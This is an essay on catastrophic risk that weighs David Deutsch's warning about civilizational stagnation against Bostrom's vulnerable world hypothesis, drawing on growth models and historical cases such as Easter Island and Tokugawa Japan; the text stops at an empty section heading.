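# Is It More Dangerous to Stop Innovating or to Keep Discovering? Natural Threats to a Stagnant Civilization and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

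## The two warnings and the terms needed to compare them

New knowledge can raise or lower a civilization's chances of survival. It has produced vaccines, which removed dangers that earlier people could do nothing about, and nuclear weapons, which created a new danger. Philosophers and economists who study catastrophic risk disagree about which effect is larger in the long run, and so about whether a civilization should keep discovering things, slow down, or stop in order to survive. Two arguments in this literature lead to opposite warnings.

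The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that stagnation is fatal. Every civilization runs into problems it did not foresee, some large enough to destroy it, and people survive such problems by creating new knowledge. A stagnant civilization, meaning one that has stopped creating new knowledge and technology by choice or otherwise, keeps its existing defences but gains no more, and eventually it meets a problem they cannot handle. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner reaches a similar view through growth theory in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

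In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of the danger of continued discovery. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is much like the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a discovery that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel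 confident that it is false.

Deutsch and Bostrom could both be right. Deutsch warns that a civilization that stops innovating for fear of a black ball will eventually die of something else, and Bostrom warns that one that carries on for fear of asteroids and plagues will eventually make a discovery that ruins it, if governance stays as it is. Stopping might be fatal over a million years, while continuing under present institutions might be fatal within a few centuries. The two warnings also conflict less as advice than they seem to, because Bostrom does not recommend a general halt. He calls the idea "exceedingly unpromising", since it would take something close to the end of inventive activity everywhere in the world, and he looks to policing and global governance for protection instead. Whether one warning outweighs the other depends on how large each danger is and when it would arrive,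 and people who argue about this often use the same words for dangers that differ in both.

### Natural and human-made risk

A natural risk comes from processes people did not cause, such as asteroid impacts, large volcanic eruptions and naturally emerging diseases. A human-made risk, often called "anthropogenic" in the literature, comes from what people do or build, such as nuclear war, climate change or a pathogen designed in a laboratory.

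Some risks have both natural and technological causes. Suppose a virus passes from a wild animal to a hunter, with no laboratory involved, and airline passengers then carry it to thirty countries in a fortnight. The virus is natural, but it spreads that quickly because of aviation. The workable convention is to classify risks by origin, which makes this one natural, while remembering that human arrangements affect how much harm it does. The record of ancient plagues is therefore not a direct measure of today's danger from natural disease, since air travel may have raised that danger and modern medicine may have lowered it. A civilization that froze its technology in its present state would still have airliners, so it would not return to the conditions under which earlier people lived.

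### Three levels of outcome

A regional disaster destroys a city, a country or a whole society while people elsewhere carry on. In Bostrom's large-scale example, the European inventions that made transoceanic travel and conquest possible were, for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, much like a black ball that somebody else had drawn.

The threshold in Bostrom's hypothesis is civilizational devastation, which he defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting more than a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is roughly 1.2 billion people. Most of humanity would survive deaths on that scale and might rebuild.

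An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, so recovery is excluded by definition.

These levels get mixed up because the two arguments use different ones. The fallen civilizations of history, which Deutsch treats as casualties of insufficient knowledge, suffered regional disasters. Bostrom deliberately sets his threshold at devastation because he wants to know when the consequences would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in surveillance and world government, and a threshold short of extinction is enough for that. He also mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis in which the outcome is existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025), covers only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero. The probability of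 devastation is always at least as high as the probability of extinction, since extinction far exceeds the 15 per cent threshold, and it could be much higher. Comparing an estimate of one with an estimate of the other therefore doesn't show which danger is larger.

The word "existential" can also settle the comparison by definition. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself, because a humanity that never advances again has lost most of what it might have become. On that usage, a civilization that stopped for good would suffer the catastrophe on the day it stopped, whatever natural threats it faced. To keep the question open, we have to count only events that kill people or wreck their societies. The value that people forgo by never advancing is a real but separate loss.

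### How risk accumulates

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. For example, the chance that a ten-year-old car fails for good in its eleventh year is a hazard rate, because it excludes cars scrapped earlier. The rate can rise as the car ages or fall after an overhaul.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate at time *s* as δ with a subscript. The probability *S* of surviving to date *t* is then

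$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s \, ds}$$

The integral is the hazard added up over time. Over the whole future, this sum is called the cumulative risk, *X*, and the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is $e^{-X}$. If a hazard stays at 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 per cent over ten thousand years and about 63 per cent over a million years. Over an unlimited future, catastrophe is certain because the sum grows without limit. If the hazard instead halves every century, the sum never exceeds about 2 in 10,000, and the civilization will very probably last indefinitely. A low hazard today therefore tells us little about survival in the distant future, which depends on whether the hazard keeps falling.

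A state risk accumulates for as long as a civilization stays in a given condition. Living beside a volcano is a state risk, because twenty years there carry about twice the danger of ten, and moving away ends it. A transition risk comes from developing a new technology. It is like crossing a minefield once, where waiting at the edge for a week does not make the crossing more dangerous. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risks "step risks", concludes that state risks give people a reason to leave the risky condition as soon as possible, whereas transition risks create no general presumption for or against delay.

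Natural risks are mostly state risks, but human-made risks can be either state or transition risks, and nuclear weapons illustrate both. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project physicists, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom recounts that further calculations indicated it would not, and that the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. Any risk of ignition was a transition risk, and it ended within moments of the test. The arsenals that followed, which peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, are a state risk, because the danger accumulates with every year they exist. A civilization that had given up invention in 1986 would have avoided any dangerous discoveries made later, but it would still have had all the warheads. Stagnation is therefore not safe if any risky technology already exists, and the December 2025 version of Trammell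 and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* criticizes earlier economic work for treating it as perfectly safe.

Transition risk does not accumulate with waiting, but waiting can also change its size. The person at the edge of the minefield may use the week to find a metal detector. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. The paper guesses that such a system would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each year of safety research lowers this figure by about one percentage point. For the natural state risk of waiting, it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent per year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes ten thousand times as much risk as it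 adds. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also judged the state risks of waiting to be low relative to the transition risk from AI.

The ratio of ten thousand is not very reliable, because the larger number in it is a guess about research that had barely begun, and the paper itself calls the estimate very uncertain. The form of the calculation is still useful. The paper's strongest reason against delaying AI has nothing to do with natural threats. During the delay, other dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology may arrive, and people would have to face them without AI's help. This objection is much weaker against a halt to all technology than against delaying AI alone, because a full halt would hold up synthetic biology as well.

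### Stopping for good, stopping for a time, and slowing down

"Stopping" can mean at least three policies, and they accumulate risk differently.

Under permanent stagnation, technology stays at one level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and is above zero at the level where progress stops, the probability of surviving indefinitely is zero. A lower hazard rate delays the catastrophe but does not prevent it. Permanent stagnation does eliminate transition risk, because nobody makes another dangerous discovery.

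A pause of fixed length adds a limited amount of state risk. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred-year pause adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a thousand-year pause about 1 in 1,000. The proof that permanent stagnation ends in disaster assumes an unlimited future, so it does not apply to a temporary pause. The same discoveries still lie ahead when the pause ends, so it reduces transition risk only if people have used the time to prepare for them or to improve the institutions that will handle them. People might lose the skills or the will to end the pause, but that is a claim about institutions and needs its own evidence.

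A civilization that progresses at half speed spends twice as long at every level of technology, including the safer ones, and accumulates twice the state risk there. It can still reach a level where the hazard is very low. The effect on transition risk depends on how the danger rises with the rate of experimentation, which nobody has measured well. *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post for business readers, notes that changing only the date of a risky experiment does not change its contribution to cumulative risk. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, however, faster growth increases transition risk, and by the same reasoning a slower pace reduces it.

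A slowdown can also be selective. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, which could make bomb-grade uranium easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A civilization that followed this advice would keep creating knowledge, so an argument against stagnation would not apply to it. Bostrom points out that the order matters even if all possible technologies will eventually appear, because a defence is worth more if it comes before the weapon.

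Some writers propose a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity would deliberate about its values before taking irreversible steps. A post-AI pause is a period after advanced AI exists in which humanity chooses to halt or limit further technological change, whether for a long reflection or for another reason.

### The question in a form that evidence can answer

The question is whether catastrophe is more probable over a given period if innovation stops or if it continues. To answer it, we must specify the length of the period, how severe an outcome must be to count, and what kind of stopping we mean. If innovation stops, the risk is the hazard from nature and existing technology, added up over the period. If it continues, new knowledge may raise or lower that hazard, and each new discovery adds its own chance of disaster.

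Which option is more dangerous can depend on the length of the period considered. Suppose that standing still carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per century, and that going on means making one discovery with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, after which the hazard falls to almost nothing. The cumulative risk of standing still is then lower for about ten thousand years and higher after that. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's 2024 working paper, an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, faster development may similarly raise the hazard rate in the short run but lower the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about what to do if one cares about the next century and the other about all future centuries.

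The evidence varies widely in quality. For natural risk, geologists and astronomers can count craters and eruption deposits, and humanity's long survival puts a limit on how high the risk can have been. The histories of particular technologies show how the same knowledge has both protected and endangered people. There is nothing to count for discoveries that nobody has made yet, so the evidence comes from expert forecasts, whose reliability is disputed, and growth models, which can show how the risks combine over time but must assume the size of each one.

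## The argument that a civilization which stops innovating will be destroyed

Deutsch makes his case against stagnation mainly in chapters 9 and 17 of his book, "Optimism" and "Unsustainable". The writer Nat Eliason reproduces many of the central passages in his notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch does not set the argument out in formal steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. However well people run a society, new problems keep arising.
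2. Nobody can foresee all of them, partly because the future depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet.
3. What people can do about a problem depends on what they know, and on the wealth their knowledge has produced.
4. A society that creates no new knowledge can therefore deal only with problems within reach of what it already knows.
5. Some of the problems that will arise lie beyond that reach and are severe enough to destroy it.

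So a society that stops creating knowledge will not survive indefinitely.

The claim about knowledge rests on Deutsch's view that people who know how can achieve any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, quotes his example of people who died of exposure before anyone could make fire, some of them lying on top of the materials they needed. The weather killed them only because they did not know how to use those materials. *Book Review*, an online summary of Deutsch's book, similarly argues that although an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, the deeper cause was their lack of a space programme.

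Deutsch argues that a civilization needs new knowledge to survive for long, but he does not claim that new knowledge guarantees survival. He warns that it would be a fallacy to expect people always to solve their problems in time, and in *The Bright Side*, an extract from his chapter on optimism, he calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

The argument's weakest step is the claim that some future problem will be both beyond a stagnant society's knowledge and bad enough to destroy it. This does not follow from the other premises, because a society could face unforeseen problems forever and survive them all. Deutsch therefore needs evidence about the world. He points out that the next large asteroid is already on its way and that only human knowledge could stop it, and he cites the civilizations that no longer exist.

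Resource depletion is another reason to believe the argument. According to Roots of Progress, the best copper ores contained 12 per cent copper or more in the eighteenth century, but ores contained less than 1 per cent by the end of the twentieth. Miners now dig about 16 times as much rock for each unit of copper as they did in 1900, but the price has stayed mostly flat because they have also become about 16 times more efficient. A civilization that froze its mining methods in 1900 would still have used up its good ore, though perhaps more slowly, and would have had no better way to mine what remained. Deutsch agrees with some of the people he criticizes on this point. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by MIT researchers, used a computer model in which technology could improve only through one-off changes, and growth ended in collapse. The report concluded that growth should stop, but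 Deutsch would say that the model described a society that had stopped solving problems and would therefore be expected to collapse.

Deutsch's explanation of failure also risks becoming true by definition. If every preventable disaster is attributed to a lack of knowledge, no collapse in history could be evidence against the theory. If a government ignores good flood maps, for example, Deutsch can reply that its people lacked the political knowledge to make it act, but he could say the same of any failure. For history to test the argument, it has to make the narrower claim that societies which had stopped creating knowledge failed for that reason, and that others would have coped.

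### Whether precaution undermines itself

In Chapter 9, Deutsch also attacks the precautionary principle. In a definition quoted by the business site Bizcommunity, he equates it with "blind pessimism", the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He argues that the principle rules out halting innovation, even though people invoke it to defend a halt. Halting is safe only if present knowledge and wealth will be enough for whatever comes, and nobody can know that they will be.

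Deutsch supports this by pointing to failed civilizations, which were so poor and understood so little of the world that caution about innovation could not have protected them. He compares such caution to wearing a blindfold to steer through dangerous waters. Anyone who thinks our own civilization is an exception has to explain how they know its knowledge does not also have dangerous gaps. He concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would require innovation, the policy that "would always have been salutary in the past".

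The first half of this argument succeeds against the strict precautionary principle that Deutsch defines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued similarly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. But a rule that forbids everything doesn't favour innovating over stopping. To support innovation, Deutsch relies on the claim that it has always been beneficial in the past, which is odd for a philosopher who denies that people learn about the future by extrapolating from the past. He could answer that he is offering an explanation (ignorance leaves people defenceless) rather than a trend. The explanation is a good one, but it is drawn from societies that could not have destroyed all of humanity with their inventions.

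Most official versions of the principle are also weaker than his. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could follow that rule by both paying for asteroid telescopes and restricting experiments on dangerous viruses. Critics such as Matt Ridley, in *How Innovation Works*, reply that regulators in practice count the hazards of a new product and ignore the harm done by the old one it would replace. If so, regulators apply the principle to only one of the two options, which is the mistake Deutsch describes.

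Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026) defends precaution on different grounds, arguing that the greatest danger lies in catastrophes that people foresee and still fail to prevent, such as a lethal airborne virus that spreads before its carriers feel ill. How much this matters depends on the share of total risk that comes from foreseeable threats. Deutsch thinks that plans against foreseeable disasters will eventually fail and cannot help with unforeseeable ones, so he gives priority to rapid progress and as much wealth as possible. His ranking of responses to climate change reflects this priority. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he puts cutting carbon dioxide emissions third, behind geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and measures to soften the effects on people. Someone who accepts all five premises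 could still reverse that order, because the premises leave open whether preventing a known problem is cheaper than solving it later.

### Wildavsky and Popper

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a related argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. Money spent on anticipation goes to dangers that somebody thought of, many of which never arrive, while wealth, skills and good communications help against almost any danger. Wildavsky also argued that the same activity often brings both safety and danger. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall, so banning it would make joggers less safe.

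Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and can prevent it without creating worse ones. His preference for resilience also depends on some people surviving the first disaster and learning from it. This is reasonable to assume for chemical spills and most epidemics. But people have to act before an event that could kill everyone, and general wealth helps only if they have already spent some of it on the right defence.

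An older source is Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which influenced Deutsch's book throughout. In Popper's reading, Plato lived through the political upheavals of Athens, concluded that all change is decay, and designed a state to stop it, with fixed classes and strict censorship. Popper's objection was mainly moral and political. He argued that once people have learned to question their institutions, rulers can stop change only by suppressing criticism, which takes more and more force and prevents the rulers from discovering their own mistakes.

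Deutsch extends this last point from politics to survival. He describes a static society as one whose customs and taboos make people act on inherited ideas, forbid variations and punish criticism of existing practices. A farmer there who notices that the soil is failing may have no acceptable way to say so or try something different. Deutsch argues that this suppression is how stagnation leads to destruction, and history offers some chance to test that claim.

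### Easter Island

Deutsch's main historical example is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a small, very remote Pacific island. Polynesian settlers reached it around 1200 and eventually cut or burned nearly all of its forest. According to NOVA's *Easter Island Origins*, they also carved more than a thousand giant stone figures, the moai, between 1300 and some time after 1700. Prospect's *What we know—and still don't know—about Easter Island* recounts that the Dutch explorer Jacob Roggeveen and his crew saw as few as 2,000 people and hardly any trees when they arrived in 1722.

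The broadcaster David Attenborough ended his television series *State of the Planet* (2000) by presenting Easter Island as a miniature Earth whose inhabitants used up their resources and suffered for it. In *Easter's End* (1995), the geographer Jared Diamond tells a similar story, in which the islanders destroyed their forest and their society then fell into chaos and cannibalism. Both men draw a lesson about restraint.

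Deutsch thinks this draws the wrong lesson from the island. The islanders "may or may not have suffered a forest-management fiasco", he writes, but everyone makes mistakes, so he tries to explain why the islanders failed to correct theirs. His answer is that their society was static. He sees the statues as a symptom of this, because the islanders kept making the same kind of thing for centuries. In *Not Merely the Finest TV Documentary Series Ever Made*, an essay for Nautilus, he credits this reading to the mathematician and broadcaster Jacob Bronowski, who described the statues in his 1973 series *The Ascent of Man* as the mark of a civilization that never took the first step towards rational knowledge.

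The writer Ronald Wright offers another reading in his book about fallen civilizations, which The BMJ describes in a blog post. In what Wright calls a "progress trap", a technique works so well that it destroys the conditions it depends on, as when hunters became so skilled that they wiped out their prey. Deutsch would accept this description, since he also thinks solutions create new problems. He and Wright disagree about whether the trap is the technique itself or the failure to invent the next one.

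All of these readings depend on a collapse before Europeans arrived, and the evidence for one has become much weaker. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo disputed the standard account in *The Statues That Walked* (2011). They argued that rats that arrived with the settlers did much of the damage to the forest by eating palm nuts, and that the population had never been very large. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues, including Hunt and Lipo, used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, plots where farmers had spread broken stone over the soil to hold moisture and nutrients. The gardens covered less than a square kilometre, a small fraction of earlier estimates, and the researchers calculated that the island could have supported only about 3,000 people. If so, Roggeveen may have seen a population near its normal size rather than the remnant of a much larger one.

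In a genetic study published in *Nature* the same year, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested whether the collapse had happened. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950 and whose remains were in a Paris museum. After a population crash, the survivors' descendants share more long stretches of identical DNA because they come from a small pool of ancestors. The team used this pattern to estimate past population sizes, and ran simulations to check that they could detect a fall from about 15,000 people to 3,000 in the 1600s, as the collapse theory proposes. They found no such fall. The population was small at settlement and then grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off around 1,500 people and smallpox killed many of those who remained. Fifteen genomes are a small sample, and the method could miss a milder decline,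 but the study rules out the catastrophe that Attenborough and Diamond described.

Deutsch hedges his claim about the forest, but not his claim that the island's civilization "collapsed" because static societies are unstable when new problems arise. If there was no collapse, the example counts against him either way. The islanders may have been as static as he says, in which case a static society lost its forest and kept going for centuries. Or they may have adapted, for example by gardening with stone, in which case they were not so static. PBS's *Easter Island Origins* favours the second view and presents recent research as evidence of innovation and resilience. The disaster that did strike the island came by ship, from societies that had more technology and carried diseases to which the islanders had no immunity.

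### Norse Greenland and Tokugawa Japan

Norse Greenland did end, after about 450 years. Settlers from Iceland founded two farming settlements there in the 980s, and left the northern one in the fourteenth century and the southern one in the fifteenth. The last written record from the colony describes a wedding in 1408. In *Collapse* (2005), Diamond blamed the colony's conservatism. The Norse kept cattle and built churches as Europeans did while the climate cooled, and never adopted the kayaks and harpoons that the Inuit nearby used to survive the same cold. His explanation would fit Deutsch's argument very well, because the Inuit already had the knowledge that the Norse lacked.

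Later archaeology suggests that the Norse were much less rigid. Chemical analysis of their bones indicates that their diet shifted from mainly farm produce to mainly marine food, largely seal. Andrew Dugmore and colleagues argued in 2012 that the colony had adapted successfully, with communal seal hunts and a trade in walrus ivory, but that its success in these specialized activities left it exposed when colder and stormier weather, a weaker ivory market and growing isolation came close together. The Inuit comparison still supports Deutsch's argument, since a group with different techniques survived where the Norse did not. But the Norse kept solving problems until they met a combination that their solutions could not handle. A colony of perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 people could fail in that way whatever its attitude to new ideas, and many of the inhabitants may have left.

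Iceland is a useful comparison because much the same people settled it and Greenland. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026), an opinion piece that restates Deutsch's argument, contrasts Easter Island with Iceland, which it describes as a society dynamic enough to keep solving its problems. That is a fair description of modern Iceland, but for most of its history Iceland was desperately poor. It had about 50,000 people in 1703 and slightly fewer a century later, after a volcanic eruption and famine in the 1780s killed around a fifth of the population. It survived those centuries with little new technology, and its main advantages over the Norse settlements in Greenland may have been that it was bigger and closer to Europe.

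Japan under the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868, is the closest historical example of a deliberate halt to innovation. The shogunate banned Japanese people from travelling abroad in the 1630s, expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. It also restricted firearm production. The country then went more than two centuries without a major war. The population stayed at around 30 million from the 1720s to the 1840s, despite terrible famines.

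Japan also faced deforestation, the problem that supposedly ruined Easter Island. By the late seventeenth century, builders had stripped much of the accessible forest. Conrad Totman describes in *The Green Archipelago* (1989) how villages and local lords first restricted felling and then learned to plant and manage trees for timber, so that the forests recovered. They developed this new knowledge under a government that was trying to prevent most kinds of change. After the shogunate relaxed its ban on foreign books in 1720, Japanese scholars also studied European medicine and astronomy, and in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anaesthesia, about four decades before American surgeons used ether. Tokugawa Japan is therefore an imperfect example of stagnation, because it evidently remained inventive in some fields while severely restricting innovation in others.

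The restrictions ended because a squadron of American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate fell fifteen years later, but the country survived and opened its first railway in 1872.

In both Japan and Easter Island, the decisive threat came from other societies that had kept developing. This is a serious reason for a single country not to stop alone, but it does not apply to a worldwide halt, in which nobody would be moving ahead. A worldwide halt would, however, remove the help that Japan had when it started again, which included foreign engineers, textbooks and machines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Technological Creativity* argues that technologically creative societies are rare in history and that, as long as some exist, others "will eventually be dragged along". If every society stopped, there would be no creative society left to bring the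 others along.

### Why "sooner or later" is not a rate

These cases give little support to the idea that stasis kills quickly. Easter Island lasted about five centuries before European contact, and Japan kept its restrictions for more than two. By Deutsch's own account, almost every society in history was static, so most of the human past is evidence that people can survive for a very long time without much innovation. In the Nautilus essay, he says our ancestor and cousin species are extinct because they hardly ever used their capacity to make progress, but one of them, *Homo erectus*, lasted for well over a million years with stone tools that changed very little.

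P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies* goes further and argues that the conservatism of such societies was sensible. Without science they had no way to test whether a new idea was true or useful, so a custom that had kept people alive for generations was safer than an untested one. This is plausible for a poor farming village, where one bad experiment with the seed corn could mean starvation and a good one might bring only a small benefit.

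There are also few dynamic societies to compare with static ones. P2P Foundation quotes Deutsch's description of the modern West as "the only known instance" of a long-lived dynamic society, and it is only a few centuries old. One case of that age can't show that dynamic societies outlast static ones, so Deutsch's argument has to rest on his explanation of why they would, which is about what happens eventually.

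Deutsch's conclusion therefore doesn't show that a limited stop would be dangerous, since a hazard that is fatal over an unlimited future may add very little risk in a century. In a passage that Eliason quotes, for example, Deutsch considers asteroid impacts with a probability of 1 in 250,000 a year. At that rate, impacts are 250,000 years apart on average, and the chance of one during a hundred-year halt is about 1 in 2,500. The total natural risk is higher, because it includes much besides asteroids.

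The unforeseeable threats that concern Deutsch most have no known rate, and he would object to assigning them one. Without a rate, no one, including Deutsch, can show whether a short stop in innovation would be safe or dangerous. However, a natural threat that struck every few centuries would have left many traces in history, so any unknown natural threat must be either rarer than that or survivable. This reasoning does not cover threats created by modern technology, such as the failure of a crop on which billions of people depend.

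The argument is also vague about what counts as destruction. A reader commenting on *Book Review* complained that Deutsch's reasoning would be unaffected if half the world died tomorrow, as long as enough people survived to carry knowledge forward. Another reader called this a gross misinterpretation. Deutsch says at length that deaths are evils, but his premises do not distinguish between the devastation of a civilization and extinction, so the complaint has some merit.

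### Stock, pace and the ability to restart

Deutsch's statement that people survive through knowledge can refer to the knowledge they already have, the rate at which they are adding to it, or their ability to start adding to it when they need to. A society with active research has all three, but one that had stopped innovating could keep its existing knowledge, and perhaps the ability to resume research, without adding anything new. The danger of stopping therefore depends on which of the three protects people.

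Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna gave the first volunteers its vaccine in mid-March. That speed depended on existing knowledge. Researchers had spent decades working out how to deliver genetic instructions into cells using messenger RNA, and some had already learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. It also depended on having laboratories, trained staff and trial procedures ready for use. Discoveries made elsewhere in science during those two months hardly mattered. A civilization that had halted new research in 2019, but kept its laboratories and staff and was willing to suspend the halt, might have developed a vaccine nearly as quickly.

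A simple condition captures this. Suppose people learn of a threat *W* years before it strikes, need *R* years to restart research, and then need *D* years to develop a defence. They are in time if

$$R + D \le W$$

The restart time *R* is zero for a civilization that never stopped innovating. If an asteroid were discovered fifty years before impact, a stagnant civilization could take fifteen years to restart and twenty to develop a defence, and still have fifteen left. A comet discovered two years before impact would leave too little time for any restart, so the outcome would depend on whether a defence already existed.

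The comet shows why Deutsch still wants rapid progress when there is no emergency. Research rarely helps with an emergency in the year it is done, but it adds to the knowledge available for later ones, including those that come with too little warning for any new research. It also shortens *D*, since people who know more usually have less left to find out. A civilization that stops making progress for a hundred years therefore ends up a hundred years behind where it would have been, and exposed to sudden threats it would otherwise have learned to handle. How bad this is depends on how often such threats occur.

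The strongest reply on Deutsch's behalf is that *R* might be very large, or infinite. A society that has gone without criticism and experiment may lose the habit, and may come to see the people who want to restart as a threat to its safety. Popper's account of arrested societies suggests how this could happen. Someone has to enforce the halt and decide which questions are too dangerous to ask, and they may well forbid asking whether the halt is still wise. In *The Bright Side* Deutsch guesses that optimism has broken out from time to time and produced a "mini-enlightenment", a burst of progress in art, science and institutions, which in every case but our own soon ended. He admits that he knows of no historian who has studied the matter. If he is right, societies lose the tradition of criticism easily and rarely recover it. It took roughly two thousand years to get from classical Athens to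 the Enlightenment, even though many of the Greek texts had survived.

Japan is evidence against this, since it industrialized within a few decades of reopening. But it had foreign models to copy, and it had never given up schools, commerce or scholarship. Deutsch's evidence about lost traditions also comes from static societies, whose cultures suppress change in general. A civilization that chose to halt certain technologies, debated the decision openly and continued to study mathematics, history and medicine would be stagnant in some fields without being static in his sense. It might not stay that way for long. Open debate would make the halt easier to end, for good reasons or bad, so the people in charge would be under pressure to restrict debate.

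A society can lose practical skills even when nobody suppresses them. *Why Civilizations Collapse* (Palladium, 2024) describes FOGBANK, a classified material that the United States needs for its nuclear weapons. Government staff knew how to make it in the 1980s, but when the responsible agency needed more, it no longer could, and re-creating the process took ten years and millions of dollars. The article treats this as a small instance of how civilizations fail, through a slow and constant loss of abilities that nobody notices until they are needed. FOGBANK is only one material, and its makers had kept it secret, which makes a technique harder to preserve. The United States also recovered the process, but it had many working chemists and well-equipped laboratories, and almost every other skill it needed was still in daily use. After a long general halt, engineers would have to recover many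 such techniques at once, and many of them would depend on one another.

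## The argument that some discoveries destroy the civilization that makes them

Engineers can forget how to make something as difficult as FOGBANK, but Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about discoveries so easy to use that nobody can get rid of them once they are made. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck rather than wise policy.

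The mathematician John von Neumann raised this worry long before Bostrom's metaphor. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he argued that technological progress was now taking place in a world both "undersized and underorganized". In earlier centuries people had absorbed more powerful technology by spreading it over a larger area, but its effects now reached the whole planet, which left no more room to expand. He thought a ban on invention would go against the spirit of industrial society, and that people would accept one only after the disasters they feared had happened. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, an online post, reproduces his modest alternative, a series of "small, correct decisions" made from day to day or year to year. Bostrom also doubts that a general ban could work, but he thinks some discoveries would leave people too little time to work out the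 right decisions as they went along.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In a thought experiment, Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and asks what Szilard could have done about it.

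Szilard first tries secrecy. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret, but if he says nothing, they will continue their research and find it themselves. He then persuades Albert Einstein to join him in writing to President Roosevelt, as happened in real life. Suppose Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, the dismissed physicists wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them work it out. Physicists in other countries make the same discovery independently.

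The government could try to confiscate the materials instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Most people would support this once a few cities had been destroyed. But some would have hidden what they needed, and extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would keep destroying cities. People would abandon the cities that remained and live without glass or electricity, while the authorities used informers, house raids and summary executions to enforce the ban. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down completely, and the explosions stop only when society is too poor to build bombs. The survivors would still remember how to build them, so the danger would return as soon as their descendants could make glass and generators again.

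Much of this is guesswork about how people would behave. They might adapt better than Bostrom expects, for example by living so far apart that one bomb would kill few of them. But a world without cities or electricity would still have lost far more than half its output, which is enough to count as civilizational devastation.

The story matters because nobody in 1933 knew how hard a bomb would be to build. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the energy itself is cheap. A kiloton of explosive energy would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity, and one American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including its development. The main protection is that plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to make, a fact of nature that physicists discovered only after they had started looking.

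### What the hypothesis states

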